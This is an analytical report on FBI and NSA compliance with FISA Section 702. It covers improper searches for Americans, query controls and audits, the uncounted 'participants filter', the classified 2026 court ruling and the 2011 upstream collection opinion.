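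The FBI said it had not used any of the information in court or for any other investigative purpose. That would limit the harm, but the court had only the FBI's word for it. In one case, an analyst's batch job for domestic terrorism investigations returned 33 items, and the FBI could not tell whether anyone had opened them.

A poorly designed screen made such queries hard to count. When a user tried to open the results of a U.S. person query, a prompt appeared with the question of whether the search was only for evidence of a crime, and "No" was already selected. A user who kept that answer had to give a reason, but the system would open the messages even if the reason was an ordinary criminal case. A user who chose "Yes" could open the results only by stating that there was a court order or an emergency.

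From late July 2020, an FBI attorney received an alert whenever a user answered "Yes" to indicate that a query was only for evidence of a crime and then accessed the messages. There had been 12 alerts by the end of October. The FBI reviewed them and decided that none of the queries had been "exclusively" for evidence of a crime, which would mean that all 12 users had chosen the wrong answer.

If any secondary interest in foreign intelligence means that a query is not "exclusively" about crime, very few queries will count as crime-only. An agent investigating a drug gang can usually say that the gang might have a foreign supplier. In another ruling from this period, the court found that a report of zero crime-only queries "strains credulity". Investigating ordinary crime is a large part of the FBI's work, and NSD had already found dozens of crime-only queries by looking at a few offices.

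On 2 September 2021, the court ordered the FBI to explain how it interpreted the parts of Section 702 about viewing foreign intelligence and information about crimes, according to a case summary by Haska (2024). The court also told the FBI to assess whether its current systems and practices complied with the law.

### Protesters, rioters and campaign donors

The best-known violations appear in the court's opinion of April 2022, which the government published on 19 May 2023. In June 2020, FBI officials ran searches related to more than 100 people arrested during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd. According to PBS's *Court says FBI broke rules when scouring foreign intelligence*, the FBI maintained that the searches were likely to find foreign intelligence, but most of its reasons are redacted in the published opinion, so outsiders cannot judge them.

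An analyst also ran 13 queries on people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, to see whether they had foreign ties. The Justice Department later concluded that the queries were not likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. Other searches used names from police homicide reports, including the names of victims, relatives and witnesses.

In the largest of these cases, an analyst ran a batch search for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst said that the campaign was a target of foreign influence, which may have been true, but NSD found that only eight of the identifiers had strong enough ties to foreign influence to meet the standard. That is about one in 2,400, almost the same proportion as in the 2019 search for 16,000 people.

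These searches alarmed both parties because they involved protests and elections. They covered people with very different politics, and the published evidence does not establish that the FBI was trying to help one political side. But a campaign donor should not have to depend on an analyst's good intentions. A search by an analyst hostile to the campaign would have carried the same risk and looked the same in the query log.

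The court called the violations persistent and widespread but approved the procedures again, mainly because the FBI had made further changes to its systems and training. The court warned that if the changes did not work, it might have to consider sharply reducing the number of FBI staff with access to the data.

### The figure of 278,000

The April 2022 opinion refers to more than 278,000 non-compliant FBI queries of raw FISA-acquired information, a category that includes data from traditional FISA wiretaps and searches as well as from Section 702. Many accounts of these years describe all of these queries as misuse of Section 702. McBrien (2023), writing for the legal site Lawfare, was therefore a little too specific in reporting that the FBI "improperly used the 702 database 278,000 times".

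Fox News' *FBI improperly used warrantless search powers 278,000 times* placed the searches in the year ending November 2021, but the opinion gives no such period. The mistake may come from ODNI's estimate that the FBI ran up to 3.4 million U.S. person queries between December 2020 and November 2021. News reports often mentioned the two numbers together.

Dividing one number by the other gives about 8 percent, which is not a meaningful error rate because the numbers cover different data and possibly different years, and the 278,000 queries may not all have concerned Americans.

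The figure counts queries, not people or decisions to break the rules. If the FBI searched for one person by name, phone number and email address, that would make three queries. One employee with a long list can add thousands. If the total counts each of the 19,000 donors as a separate query, that one batch job makes up about 7 percent of it.

The figure includes only violations that the government had found and reported, so the true number of improper queries could be considerably higher.

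## Which records and audits catch improper searches

Between 2019 and 2024, the FBI, the Justice Department and Congress responded to the improper searches with seven main controls. Some can stop an improper search before it runs, and others help auditors find it afterwards. Several work only if the analyst has first correctly marked the search as concerning an American.

### Labels, reasons and defaults

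An analyst who wants to search for the machine-tool dealer's email address must label it as a U.S. person term, a presumed U.S. person term or neither. The label determines whether the system prompts the analyst for a written reason and a lawyer's approval, and whether NSD will automatically check the search later. If the analyst labels the dealer as a foreigner, none of these three protections applies.

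In 2021, NSD found more than 60,000 mislabelled queries, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. In over 90 percent of them, FBI staff had searched for an American without labelling the search that way. Many of the errors came from large batch jobs. By 2022 and 2023, most errors were searches for foreigners labelled as searches for Americans, which does little harm because it gives the foreigner extra protection. In March 2025, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court cited a quarterly report that still showed 56 searches for Americans without the right label and 261 searches that wrongly carried it. The FBI had made 113 of the 261 errors on purpose while testing its systems, but the court still thought its records needed to improve.

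The FBI has made it harder for staff to avoid writing a reason for each search. At first, in 2019, staff could pick a ready-made reason from a menu. In September 2021 the court doubted that this amounted to a statement of facts, and that autumn the FBI replaced the menu with an empty text box. Staff still filled in the box after running the search, and some found ways to read the results without filling it in. Since September 2023, the system has required the reason before it runs the search, so an analyst who realizes there are no facts to write down can stop before searching.

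A third change protects against accidental searches of Section 702 data. The FBI had included this data in searches by default because it did not want staff to miss a threat. In June and August 2021, it reversed the default on its two main search systems, so an analyst who forgets about the setting now leaves the data out, even when it would be relevant.

The number of U.S. person queries then fell from 2,964,643 in the year to November 2021 to 119,383 in the following year. (The first figure leaves out duplicates, unlike the early estimate of up to 3.4 million.) Batch jobs for one investigation into foreign hackers had inflated the 2021 total, so the new default does not explain the whole fall. But the later figure is still 86 percent below the 852,894 queries in the year to November 2020. In 2022 the court saw no apparent explanation other than the new default for the decline in the first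 months after the change.

### Approval before the search

Since 20 April 2024, the day RISAA became law, analysts have also needed approval for each U.S. person query, unless the query could help prevent death or serious injury. RISAA lets a supervisor or an attorney approve, but as of October 2025 the FBI accepted only attorneys. The analyst sends a form to the attorney, who considers the facts before the search is run. After approval, the analyst enters the attorney's name and the approval date in the search system.

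The Deputy Director, the FBI's second-highest official, must approve some searches, including those for elected officials, political candidates, political organisations and journalists. In the first year under RISAA, FBI staff labelled 1,075 queries as sensitive, a category that also covers religious organisations and some other delicate matters. NSD found none that failed the query standard, but it found nine sensitive queries that lacked the necessary approval. In seven cases, an analyst correctly told an FBI attorney that the searches concerned the media and needed the Deputy Director's approval. The attorney approved the searches without reminding the analyst to get that approval, and the analyst ran them without marking them as sensitive.

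Paul Abbate, the Deputy Director until January 2025, remembered turning down several requests. The FBI could not say which ones, because it keeps records only of the requests that a Deputy Director approves. The Inspector General's office recommended recording refusals too, and suggested that a spreadsheet would be enough. The FBI replied that this would use resources without further protecting Americans' privacy. That objection is weak, because an auditor who sees only the approvals cannot tell whether a Deputy Director applies the same standard to both parties' candidates.

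RISAA bars political appointees from approving sensitive searches and batch jobs, but the FBI says its Director is its only political appointee. Dan Bongino had not been a career FBI employee when he became Deputy Director in March 2025, but the FBI classed the post as a career appointment, so the bar did not apply to him.

All these approvals come from inside the FBI. More than 25 civil society groups asked Congress on 12 November 2026 to require a warrant or other court order instead, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. A similar proposal failed in the House in 2024 in a 212–212 tie, according to the Nextgov/FCW news report *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*.

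From June 2021, an FBI attorney had to approve any batch job that would produce 100 or more queries, and since September 2023 the rule has covered all batch jobs. An attorney would probably have stopped the search for 19,000 campaign donors if they had asked what connected each donor to a foreign power. FBI staff ran 51 batch jobs between March and May 2022, but no more than ten in any quarter from September 2023 to May 2025. NSD checks every batch job. It traced tens of thousands of improper queries to batch jobs run from 2019 to 2021, but has found only two batch jobs that failed the query standard since the FBI extended the rule.

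A few batch jobs can still produce many queries. The FBI ran 3,486 approved batch queries in the year to November 2025, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026). If a batch job contains 49 foreigners and one American, the FBI counts all 50 searches as U.S. person queries. Batch jobs may therefore account for up to 47% of the 7,413 U.S. person queries that the FBI reported for that year.

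### Audits and discipline afterwards

The 180-day audit, which RISAA introduced, covers every query that the FBI labels as a U.S. person query. NSD receives logs from the FBI each week and starts reviewing the previous week's searches. Its lawyers have no direct access to the search systems. If the log and the approval form leave a question open, they email the analyst or the office's lawyer. The audit can catch an analyst who had a poor reason, lacked approval or searched for something other than the approved term.

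Under disciplinary rules that the FBI introduced in June 2023, an employee who runs an improper query through negligence loses access to FISA data until they complete retraining. After a second case within 24 months, the employee must also sit in on an NSD review and have an attorney approve all their queries for two weeks to a year. After a third, the FBI reviews whether the employee should have access at all. The FBI refers suspected reckless or deliberate misconduct to its Inspection Division. In July 2024, it added possible consequences for people who approve improper queries.

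Few employees have faced these penalties. The FBI decided more than 800 cases between June 2023 and November 2024 and found negligence in six. In one of the six, an employee had labelled an American as a foreigner to read the search results without writing a reason. The FBI referred one other employee to the Inspection Division to establish whether that person had deliberately avoided seeking approval for searches about journalists. No employee was found negligent twice. The low numbers make sense if most errors were typing mistakes, but they also mean the harsher penalties remain almost untested.

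### Why the error rates do not form a trend

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has reported how often the queries in NSD's reviews failed the query standard and how often they had the wrong label.

| Court opinion | Failed the query standard | Had the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| April 2024 | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| September 2024 | 1.1% | 7.5% |
| March 2025 | 0.9% | No rate given |

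Failures of the standard more than doubled and then fell by about three-quarters, while labelling errors fell by more than half and then tripled. These swings more likely reflect which offices NSD reviewed than changes in how careful FBI staff were. Staff would have had to become much more careless about the facts and much more careful about labels in a single year, then reverse both within months. NSD planned to visit the four largest field offices every other year and the rest every three or four years, so each opinion pools results from a different group of offices. The court noted that the 7.5 percent figure came from a smaller sample in which one office had made a disproportionate number of the errors.

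The March 2025 figure shows how much the mix of divisions matters. NSD reviewed 19,364 queries from 17 FBI divisions and found that 171, or 0.9 percent, failed the standard. Rates for individual divisions ranged from zero to 11.6 percent, excluding one division that had run no queries. The division with the highest rate had 46 failures in 396 queries, accounting for 2 percent of all queries and 27 percent of failures. Without it, the overall rate would be 0.7 percent. If every division that ran queries counts equally, however, the average is 1.5 percent. The same reviews can therefore show either an improvement or a decline in compliance from September's failure rate of 1.1 percent.

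Even the worst division's record may be less alarming than it looks. The Inspector General's office describes one employee who broke the rules 43 times in this period by searching for spam to mark it as uninteresting. The court began allowing such searches in September 2024. The published documents do not show which division this employee worked in, but if it was the worst one, these searches accounted for nearly all of its failures.

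The mix of searches also changed. After RISAA required a separate audit of U.S. person queries, the figures for some divisions left those queries out. The resulting rate is therefore not comparable with one from 2023 that included searches for Americans.

In the separate audit, NSD checks every query that FBI staff label as a U.S. person query, so its choice of offices cannot distort the result. By 14 March 2025, NSD had reported to the court on 4,732 of these queries, and 31 of them, or 0.66 percent, had failed the standard.

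### What a sample misses

Sampling is particularly bad at finding large batch jobs. Suppose FBI staff carry out 1,000 search sessions in a year. One session is a batch job with 16,000 improper queries, about the size of the one from August 2019. The other 999 sessions contain a total of 84,000 queries, all proper. The true error rate across all queries is 16 percent.

An auditor picks 100 sessions at random. There is a 90 percent chance that the batch job is not among them, in which case the auditor finds no errors. If the batch job is among them, the auditor will typically find that about 66 percent of the sampled queries were improper, because that one session contains more queries than the other 99 combined. The auditor will almost never get a result near 16 percent.

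An auditor who reviews a fraction *f* of the sessions has a 1 − *f* chance of missing any particular one, and a chance of roughly (1 − *f*)ᵏ of missing all of *k* bad sessions. With a 10 percent sample, the auditor has a 35 percent chance of missing all of ten bad sessions, and needs 29 bad sessions for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. A sample will therefore probably reveal a mistake that many analysts make, but will probably miss a single disastrous search. Auditors can solve this by checking every batch job and sampling only the smaller searches. NSD now does this, and it takes little effort because there are so few batch jobs.

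A full audit of U.S. person queries also solves the sampling problem, but only for queries that are labeled correctly. Suppose the analyst who is curious about the dealer next door marks her as a foreigner. The search will not appear on the list of U.S. person queries, so NSD will find it only by checking a sample of the others. NSD's office reviews generally cover 60 to 90 days of searches. If NSD visits the analyst's office every three or four years, a given search has a 4 to 8 percent chance of falling within a review period. NSD also takes small samples from across the FBI. One sample of 498 queries, from 45 field offices and seven headquarters units, included two mislabeled searches for Americans.

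In all, NSD found 66 searches for Americans among roughly 11,000 that FBI staff had labelled as not involving Americans, or 0.6 percent. One employee who relied on outdated guidance was responsible for 37 of them. The FBI does not publish how many searches get this label, but the 18 field offices and one headquarters division in NSD's reviews ran at least 10,667 in periods of two or three months. If the whole FBI runs 100,000 a year, about 600 searches for Americans would escape the full audit at the same error rate.

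Neither method can find a search that the system did not record as a query, as happened with the participants filter.

### The Inspector General's review

RISAA required the Inspector General's office to review the FBI's searches, and the office published its results in October 2025. Its staff interviewed 26 people, read court filings, internal audits and approval records, and watched demonstrations of the search systems. They took the number of improper queries from NSD's findings, which cover the year beginning 20 April 2024.

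In that year NSD audited about 9,089 U.S. person queries and found that 127 broke the rules, or 1.4 percent. (This total includes repeated searches for the same term, which ODNI's yearly figures leave out.) Of the 127, 68 failed the query standard:

- In 37 cases, the analyst had mistyped the search term. NSD counts this as a failure because the analyst has no facts to justify a search for the mistyped name or number.
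- In 13 cases, the search was too broad, nearly always because the analyst had forgotten to apply a limit, such as a type of case, that was part of the approved request.
- In 18 cases, the facts did not justify the search.

Most of the other violations were searches without an attorney's approval, and nearly half of those took place in the first two months of the new rule.

These results suggest that the approval rule works well against poor reasoning, since only about one query in 500 lacked enough facts. It does much less to prevent mistakes analysts make after approval. Better software could prevent many of these. The approval form is separate from the FBI's main search system, which staff called "ancient" and "brittle", and several wanted the FBI to combine the two. The main system is too old for that, and the FBI had no firm date for replacing it.

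NSD found 127 improper U.S. person queries, and FBI offices reported only four more themselves. The offices may not have been hiding errors, since they knew NSD would check every labelled query anyway. But if overseers had relied on the offices' own reports, they would have learned about only 3 percent of the known violations.

The Inspector General's office concluded that the widespread improper searches of a few years earlier seemed to have stopped. It did not try to measure how much each reform had contributed, because the FBI had adopted so many within a few years. Failure rates suggest that much of the improvement came before RISAA, after the FBI had changed the default, restricted batch jobs and improved its guidance. In NSD's reviews, the share of queries that failed the standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022 and to less than 1 percent in the year after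 RISAA. The FBI's internal auditors found failure rates of 18 percent in a sample that ended in March 2021 and 4 percent in one that ended a year later. Both sets of figures have the usual problems of sampling, and the auditors' samples also included searches of data from traditional FISA surveillance.

Because the review relies on NSD, it can show that the FBI follows the standard as NSD understands it, but not that NSD understands it correctly. This matters most where the law is unclear. In 2021 the court found that the FBI was interpreting the standard in an "unreasonably lenient" way and that the FBI and NSD still did not agree on its meaning. A later ruling can also turn a search that nobody objected to into a violation, according to the review itself.

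The figures also cover only one year. Staff had just received new instructions and knew that auditors would check everything they did, so the FBI may have been more careful than usual. The Inspector General's office said it could not conclude that the problems were entirely in the past and recommended that NSD keep auditing every U.S. person query.

### Are analysts searching too little?

Several FBI and NSD officials worried instead that analysts were failing to run searches that could reveal a threat. The FBI's U.S. person queries had fallen from 57,094 in the year ending November 2023 to 5,518 in the following year. The officials blamed the paperwork, the repeated questions from auditors and the fear of punishment, which some employees called "FISA jail". A search often finds nothing, so an analyst may decide it is not worth the trouble.

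There is little evidence for this. Nobody had studied why the number fell, and none of the employees who ran searches told the Inspector General's office that they were reluctant to do so themselves, only that they had heard colleagues were. People may not want to admit to an inspector that they are avoiding part of their job, so their answers do not settle the question.

Figures for the following year provide a rough check. The FBI's queries rose by about a third, to 7,413 in the year to November 2025. The FBI told two senators in a letter that 38 percent of its queries returned any Section 702 information in 2024 and 28 percent in 2025, Nextgov/FCW reported. If those percentages apply to the published totals, about 2,100 queries returned Section 702 information in each year, although the FBI ran almost 1,900 more queries in the second.

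This is evidence against the idea that analysts had been missing many obvious finds in the database. It cannot rule out that they missed a few important ones, since one message can matter more than a thousand others. ODNI points out that an empty result can also be useful, because it may show that a person who seemed suspicious is of no interest. To test whether analysts missed important finds, someone could sample closed investigations and ask whether a lawful search that nobody ran would have helped.

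### The auditors' own position

The FBI's own auditors have lost standing within the bureau since the reforms. Attorney General William Barr authorised an Office of Internal Auditing in 2020, led by an Assistant Director, a senior FBI executive. In March 2025, the office's staff learned that it would become part of the Inspection Division and lose its Assistant Director post. The Assistant Director resigned in April, and an acting section chief took over. The Justice Department had not approved the change by October 2025.

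The office has never had enough people. During the Inspector General's review, its national security unit had three FBI employees and three contract auditors, with more than a dozen jobs unfilled. Candidates were waiting for background checks when the government froze civilian hiring in January 2025. The contract that supplied half of the unit's auditors was due to end in 2026. NSD officials also said that the office did not know enough about the query standard to decide on its own what the government must report to the court.

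Its weakness matters because Congress had planned for it to take over from NSD. Under RISAA, NSD's duty to audit every U.S. person query would end when the Attorney General certified that the FBI had its own auditing process, or on 20 April 2026 at the latest. The Inspector General's office wanted NSD to continue anyway and the internal auditors to examine areas that NSD does not cover. The FBI said in September 2025 that it would keep working with NSD to review all these queries. But unless Congress moved the date, the full audit has depended since April on the Justice Department's willingness to pay for it. NSD had already warned that staff shortages and other work might force it to reconsider its plans for checking the remaining searches.

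## Search filters that were not treated as queries, and the unpublished 2026 ruling

Until early 2025, an FBI analyst could call up the machine-tool dealer's messages without typing her name or address. One of the FBI's systems had an "advanced filter function", which NSD calls the participants filter in its notices. As the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described it in March 2025, a user first picked an FBI case file or a targeted account, such as the broker's, from a drop-down menu or through a search bar. The system then listed the "participants", the people who had been in touch with the target, and showed how many times each appeared. An analyst who saw the dealer's address with a 14 beside it could select it and read those 14 messages.

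The FBI did not treat this selection as a query, so the analyst did not have to label it, write down a reason or ask a lawyer. An analyst who was merely curious about the dealer next door could have read her messages this way, and NSD's audit of U.S. person queries would have missed it.

### Sorting old results or running a new search

Under FISA, a query is the use of at least one search term to retrieve unminimized Section 702 information about Americans from an agency's systems. The FBI's procedures use almost the same definition but cover everyone's information, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. Typing the dealer's address into a search box clearly fits both definitions.

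The filter was harder to classify because the analyst had already called up the broker's messages and was entitled to read them. On one view, selecting the dealer only sorted those messages, much as an email program can group messages by sender. On the other, her address was a query term that the software used to retrieve her messages from the raw data.

There are arguments for the sorting view. An analyst with a good reason to read the broker's mail may read all of it, including the dealer's 14 messages, without separate approval for the dealer. A filter could also protect privacy if it lets the analyst read only a suspected missile supplier's messages and leave everyone else's unread.

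But the filter also changes whose messages the analyst reads. An analyst working through 20,000 of the broker's messages may never reach the dealer's, while one who picks her from a list reads only hers. The rules on U.S. person queries exist to control that kind of attention to one American, and it makes little difference to her whether the analyst typed her address or clicked on it.

The rules on justification, approval, records and audits applied to the selection if it was a query, but not if it was only sorting.

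### How NSD reached its answer

According to the Brennan Center's one-page briefing *FISA Section 702* (2026), the Justice Department's overseers learned of the filter in August 2024, four months after RISAA made approval and auditing mandatory. The court raised the matter in a footnote to its 17 September opinion. It ordered the government to keep reporting on whether the filter ran queries and, if so, whether the FBI had followed the rules for them.

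On 7 February 2025, almost five months later, NSD concluded that selecting participants in order to read their communications amounted to querying raw data, with the participants' accounts as the query terms. NSD specifically rejected the idea that the filter merely sorted the results of earlier queries.

It could not tell the court whether those queries had been proper because it had no access to historical data about them. NSD was still working with the FBI to find out what records the system might have made and kept. The FBI switched off the filter at NSD's direction. According to a 10 March letter to the court, if the FBI decided to reactivate the filter, it would notify the court and explain how it would comply with the query rules.

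Self-reporting partly worked here, since the court learned about the filter within weeks of the overseers doing so, well before NSD had settled the legal question. But the tool apparently stayed in use for months while NSD considered that question. In the same September opinion, the court had pressed the government on whether the NSA could suspend its automatic searches, which raised a similar problem. The March 2025 opinion mentions no such request about the filter.

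The missing search records did more lasting damage than the delay. An auditor can correct a mislabeled search if there is a record of it, but NSD had no records to work from. The FBI could have avoided this by logging which raw messages each employee opened and what selection had led to them. NSD could then have checked the old searches, however the lawyers had classified them at the time.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court did not say how many employees had used the filter or how many Americans they had selected. Some of the searches may have been justified, since a person who writes to a missile broker is often of legitimate interest. But if FBI staff did not know that they were running queries, they would not have asked for the required approval, so any American they selected after 20 April 2024 was probably the subject of an unapproved search.

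### What the filter does to the official figures

The low error rate in NSD's full audit and the 98.9 percent compliance rate in an official fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), cover only searches that the FBI had identified as U.S. person queries, so they leave out searches through the filter.

A small number of such searches would greatly lower the compliance rate. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees ran Section 702 queries in that year, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. If they selected Americans through the filter 2,000 times, or about once each, adding those unapproved searches to the 9,089 queries that NSD audited would lower that year's compliance rate from 98.6 percent to about 81 percent. The actual number of these searches is unknown and could be far lower or higher.

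The Brennan Center argues that the reported fall in U.S. person queries is unreliable for the same reason. This point is correct but limited, because the fall was very large, from 57,094 to 5,518 in a year. To offset it, FBI staff would have had to use the filter to select Americans more than 51,000 times, or roughly 26 times per employee. If the filter was already in use the year before, that year's figure is also too low. The FBI probably ran far fewer searches for Americans, but the published totals cannot show how many fewer.

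### The ruling of 17 March 2026

A year after the FBI switched off the filter, the court objected to similar tools. It approved the Section 702 certifications on 17 March 2026, but the opinion is still classified, and the official statements about it are short.

Most of the official account came from unclassified talking points, which Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* quotes as acknowledging that the government's proposed approach to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies". The administration said it was working quickly to understand how the order would affect intelligence work. It had until 16 April, exactly 30 days after the ruling, to appeal or correct the problems. FISA allows 30 days for correcting a legal defect, so the court probably issued a formal order to fix the tools or stop using them.

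The talking points do not mention filters. That detail came from one of two people who spoke anonymously to Nextgov/FCW and described concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The New York Times also reported that agencies would have to redesign the tools. According to the Times, the judge reasoned that narrowing a foreign target's messages to those of one American turns the search into a U.S. person query. This reasoning resembles NSD's earlier conclusion about the participants filter, but Nextgov/FCW had not confirmed it.

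The Brennan Center, relying on the Times and The Washington Post, wrote that the FBI had been using a second filter, "seemingly with DOJ's blessing", and that the NSA and the CIA had similar ones. A summary of the Oversight Board's report by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, offers some support for this. According to the summary, officials did not originally consider narrowing the results a separate query, but the Justice Department had since decided that it was one, and use of the tool "now is recorded". It would be odd to record the use of a tool that was still switched off, so the FBI may have restored the filter in some form or replaced it.

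If the Justice Department did approve the second filter, the case shows a limit of Rule 13. NSD has to report breaches the government discovers, but the government will not discover a breach in something its own lawyers consider lawful. A judge has to find the error, and can only do so if somebody describes the tool accurately enough. The talking points refer to a "proposed approach", which suggests that the government had at least explained to the court what it wanted to do.

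The same phrase does not make clear how much had already gone wrong. Taken literally, it means the government conceded a possible fault in a plan. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and a longtime critic of the programme, has described the opinion as detailing serious violations, The Intercept (2026) reported. Both descriptions could be accurate if the agencies were already using the tools when they asked the court to approve them. Wyden has read the opinion, but he wants tighter laws and the administration wanted a renewal without changes, so both had reason to choose their words carefully.

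Wyden has also warned that a secret legal interpretation would shock Americans. Sources told Mother Jones that his warning concerned a different classified opinion, although some reporters had assumed it was about this ruling (*Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law*, 2026).

The ruling would affect the NSA and the CIA differently from the FBI, because RISAA's rules on approval and the full audit cover only FBI queries. But the NSA already required advance approval for every U.S. person query, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and both agencies have long made staff write down their reasons. A filter that does not count as a query would bypass those rules too.

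It is not clear what happened after 16 April. An appeal would have gone to the FISCR, which also works in secret. *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law* (Starks, 2026), a late-October account of the dispute, mentions neither an appeal nor a result. The agencies may have redesigned the tools, switched them off or won permission to keep them.

### The missed release date

The Director of National Intelligence must review court opinions that contain significant legal interpretations and make them public within 180 days (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). The deadline for the March ruling was 13 September 2026.

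The Senate had tried to get the opinion sooner. At the end of April, Senator Ron Wyden wanted to attach a declassification requirement to a 45-day extension of Section 702. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Intelligence Committee, objected, according to The American Prospect (2026). As a concession, Cotton and the committee's senior Democrat, Mark Warner, agreed to write to the administration. In their letter, quoted in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* from Wyden's office, they said they expected publication within 15 days so that the opinion could inform the debate.

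The two senators' target date was 15 May, and the administration let it pass, as Senator Ron Wyden's office later complained. Their letter was only a request, but the administration was legally required to meet the September deadline, and Attorney General Todd Blanche had promised lawmakers that it would.

On 26 October, Wyden and Adam Schiff, another Democrat, wrote to Blanche and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. They argued that lawmakers "must be able to discuss these abuses openly" while deciding whether to renew the law. In June, Wyden (2026) had urged colleagues to read a classified letter about the ruling in the Senate's secure offices, but senators who did so could not repeat the details in a public debate or check them with an outside expert.

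Civil liberties groups told congressional leaders in a separate letter that Congress should not renew Section 702 until the administration released the opinion. Warner's position was milder. His spokesperson told Starks that Clayton's two predecessors had not responded to the committee's request, but that Warner expected Clayton to release the opinion as the law required.

ODNI and the Justice Department did not immediately answer Starks's questions. They could have legitimate reasons for caution, since a detailed account of search tools might help a foreign intelligence service learn what the agencies can find. That would be a better reason to redact the document than to withhold all of it. The government released the previous year's opinion on 12 September 2025, 178 days after the court issued it. It blacked out the name of the FBI's system but left in a clear description of how the filter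 worked.

### Lawsuits for the opinion and the incident records

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, asked ODNI for the opinion in October 2026 under the Freedom of Information Act. ODNI did not respond, and on 24 November EPIC sued in the federal district court in Washington. EPIC argues that access is especially urgent because the secret order is the only legal document allowing the programme to continue.

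The suit may get ODNI to answer without getting the opinion published, because the Act lets agencies withhold properly classified information. The separate duty to publish surveillance court opinions, which Congress created in 2015, could also be hard to enforce. A federal court weakened that duty in March 2019, in a case brought by EFF, a digital rights group.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, is seeking records of the incidents themselves under the Freedom of Information Act. In October 2025, Dreid (2025) reported in *DC Think Tank Says It Wants FBI FISA Compliance Docs* that the institute had sued over records of an FBI audit of Section 702 compliance. The case came before James Boasberg, who had ruled against the FBI's query procedures in 2018 while serving on the FISC. On 18 March 2026, the day after the secret ruling, Boasberg gave the FBI until 10 April to process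 28 pages of its correspondence with Congress about compliance incidents.

*Trump DOJ Continues To Withhold FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records* (Eddington, 2026) gives Cato's account of what followed. On Monday 13 April, the Justice Department emailed 14 heavily redacted pages and withheld the other 14 completely, citing national security or the protection of intelligence sources and methods. The deadline had been the previous Friday, so the delay was short. Eddington's stronger complaint is that a date on the documents shows the FBI had finished reviewing them by 23 March, but it held them for three weeks, until two days before a scheduled vote on renewing Section 702.

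Cato is also seeking the FBI's communications with the rest of the Justice Department and its correspondence with the FISC and the FISCR, which could include incident notices. The request also concerns a December 2024 ruling by LaShann DeArcy Hall, a federal judge in New York, in the case of Agron Hasbajrami. According to Eddington, the judge held that searching Section 702 data for an American is a Fourth Amendment search that requires a warrant. If higher courts adopted that view, whether an analyst needed a warrant before picking the dealer from a list would depend on the definition of a query.

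## Correcting a false account of a whole programme: the 2011 upstream ruling

The participants filter was one tool in one FBI system. In May 2011 the government had to correct a much larger error. For years it had given the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a wrong description of what the NSA was collecting from the internet backbone. In the court's *Memorandum Opinion* of 3 October 2011, Judge John Bates reconstructed what the NSA had been doing and ruled part of it unlawful. According to Haska, the government released a redacted copy after EFF requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

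### Messages that came in bundles

In 2011 the NSA was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702. About 91 percent came from service providers, which handed over individual messages from a target's account. The rest came from upstream collection, in which NSA equipment copied any passing traffic that contained a target's email address or other selector.

The court knew that this equipment picked up messages to and from targets, as well as "about" communications, which are messages between two other people that mention a target's address. But the government had assured the court that the NSA collected only certain categories of "about" communications.

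The court did not know that the equipment copied "transactions" rather than individual messages. A transaction is a set of data packets that a device on the internet can read as a unit. Many transactions contain one message, but others are bundles of several, which the NSA called multi-communication transactions. If a target's address appeared anywhere in a bundle, the NSA acquired the whole bundle. The equipment generally could not distinguish a bundle from a single message, so it could not pick out the relevant part. It also did not limit collection to the categories of "about" communications that the government had described.

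Suppose a dentist in Ohio opens a webmail account that the provider keeps on a server abroad. The provider sends 30 messages to the dentist's screen in one stream, and one of them is a newsletter that contains the Istanbul broker's address. If the stream crosses a link that the NSA monitors, the NSA gets all 30 messages, including one from a patient who lives two streets from the dentist. Neither the dentist nor the patient has ever dealt with the broker.

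The patient's message was "wholly domestic", meaning that the sender and every recipient were in the United States. The court had understood that the NSA's technical safeguards would keep such messages out, with exceptions possible only in theory.

### Five months of questions

The government asked the court on 20 and 22 April 2011 to renew its Section 702 certifications. On 2 May it sent the court a letter titled "Clarification" under Rule 13(a), which requires the government to correct misstatements. Judge Bates wrote that the new information "fundamentally alters" the court's understanding of the programme. The published opinion does not explain what prompted the letter or when anyone at the NSA first realised that the court misunderstood the programme.

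On 5 May the government asked for an extension of the court's usual 30-day deadline because it could not supply the missing facts in time. Four days later the court agreed and ordered written answers to a list of questions. The collection appeared to go beyond what the court had approved, and perhaps beyond what Section 702 allowed.

The government answered on 1 June, and again on 28 June after follow-up questions. On 8 July the court told senior Justice Department officials that it still had serious concerns. It extended its deadline twice more, held a hearing on 7 September and received the last written submission on 13 September.

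The old certifications remained in force while the court considered the new ones, so the extensions prolonged the NSA's collection of bundles, which continued for the 154 days between the letter and the ruling. The court could have refused more time, but it would then have had to decide without knowing how many domestic messages were involved.

The government itself did not know that the NSA's upstream data contained wholly domestic communications. In June it still asserted that the NSA had never found one. On 16 August, 39 days after the July meeting, it reported that a manual check had found some.

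### From ten bundles to tens of thousands of messages

The NSA had drawn a random sample of 50,440 transactions from the more than 13.25 million it collected upstream between January and June 2011. About 90 percent of the sample were single messages. The other 5,081 were bundles of messages, and NSA reviewers found that ten of these bundles contained at least one wholly domestic message.

Applying the sample's rate of 10 in 50,440 to the full 13.25 million gives about 2,600 bundles in six months. Because the sample contained only ten, the true figure could easily be much lower or higher, and the NSA gave a range of 996 to 4,965. Bates doubled this range to get roughly 2,000 to 10,000 bundles a year.

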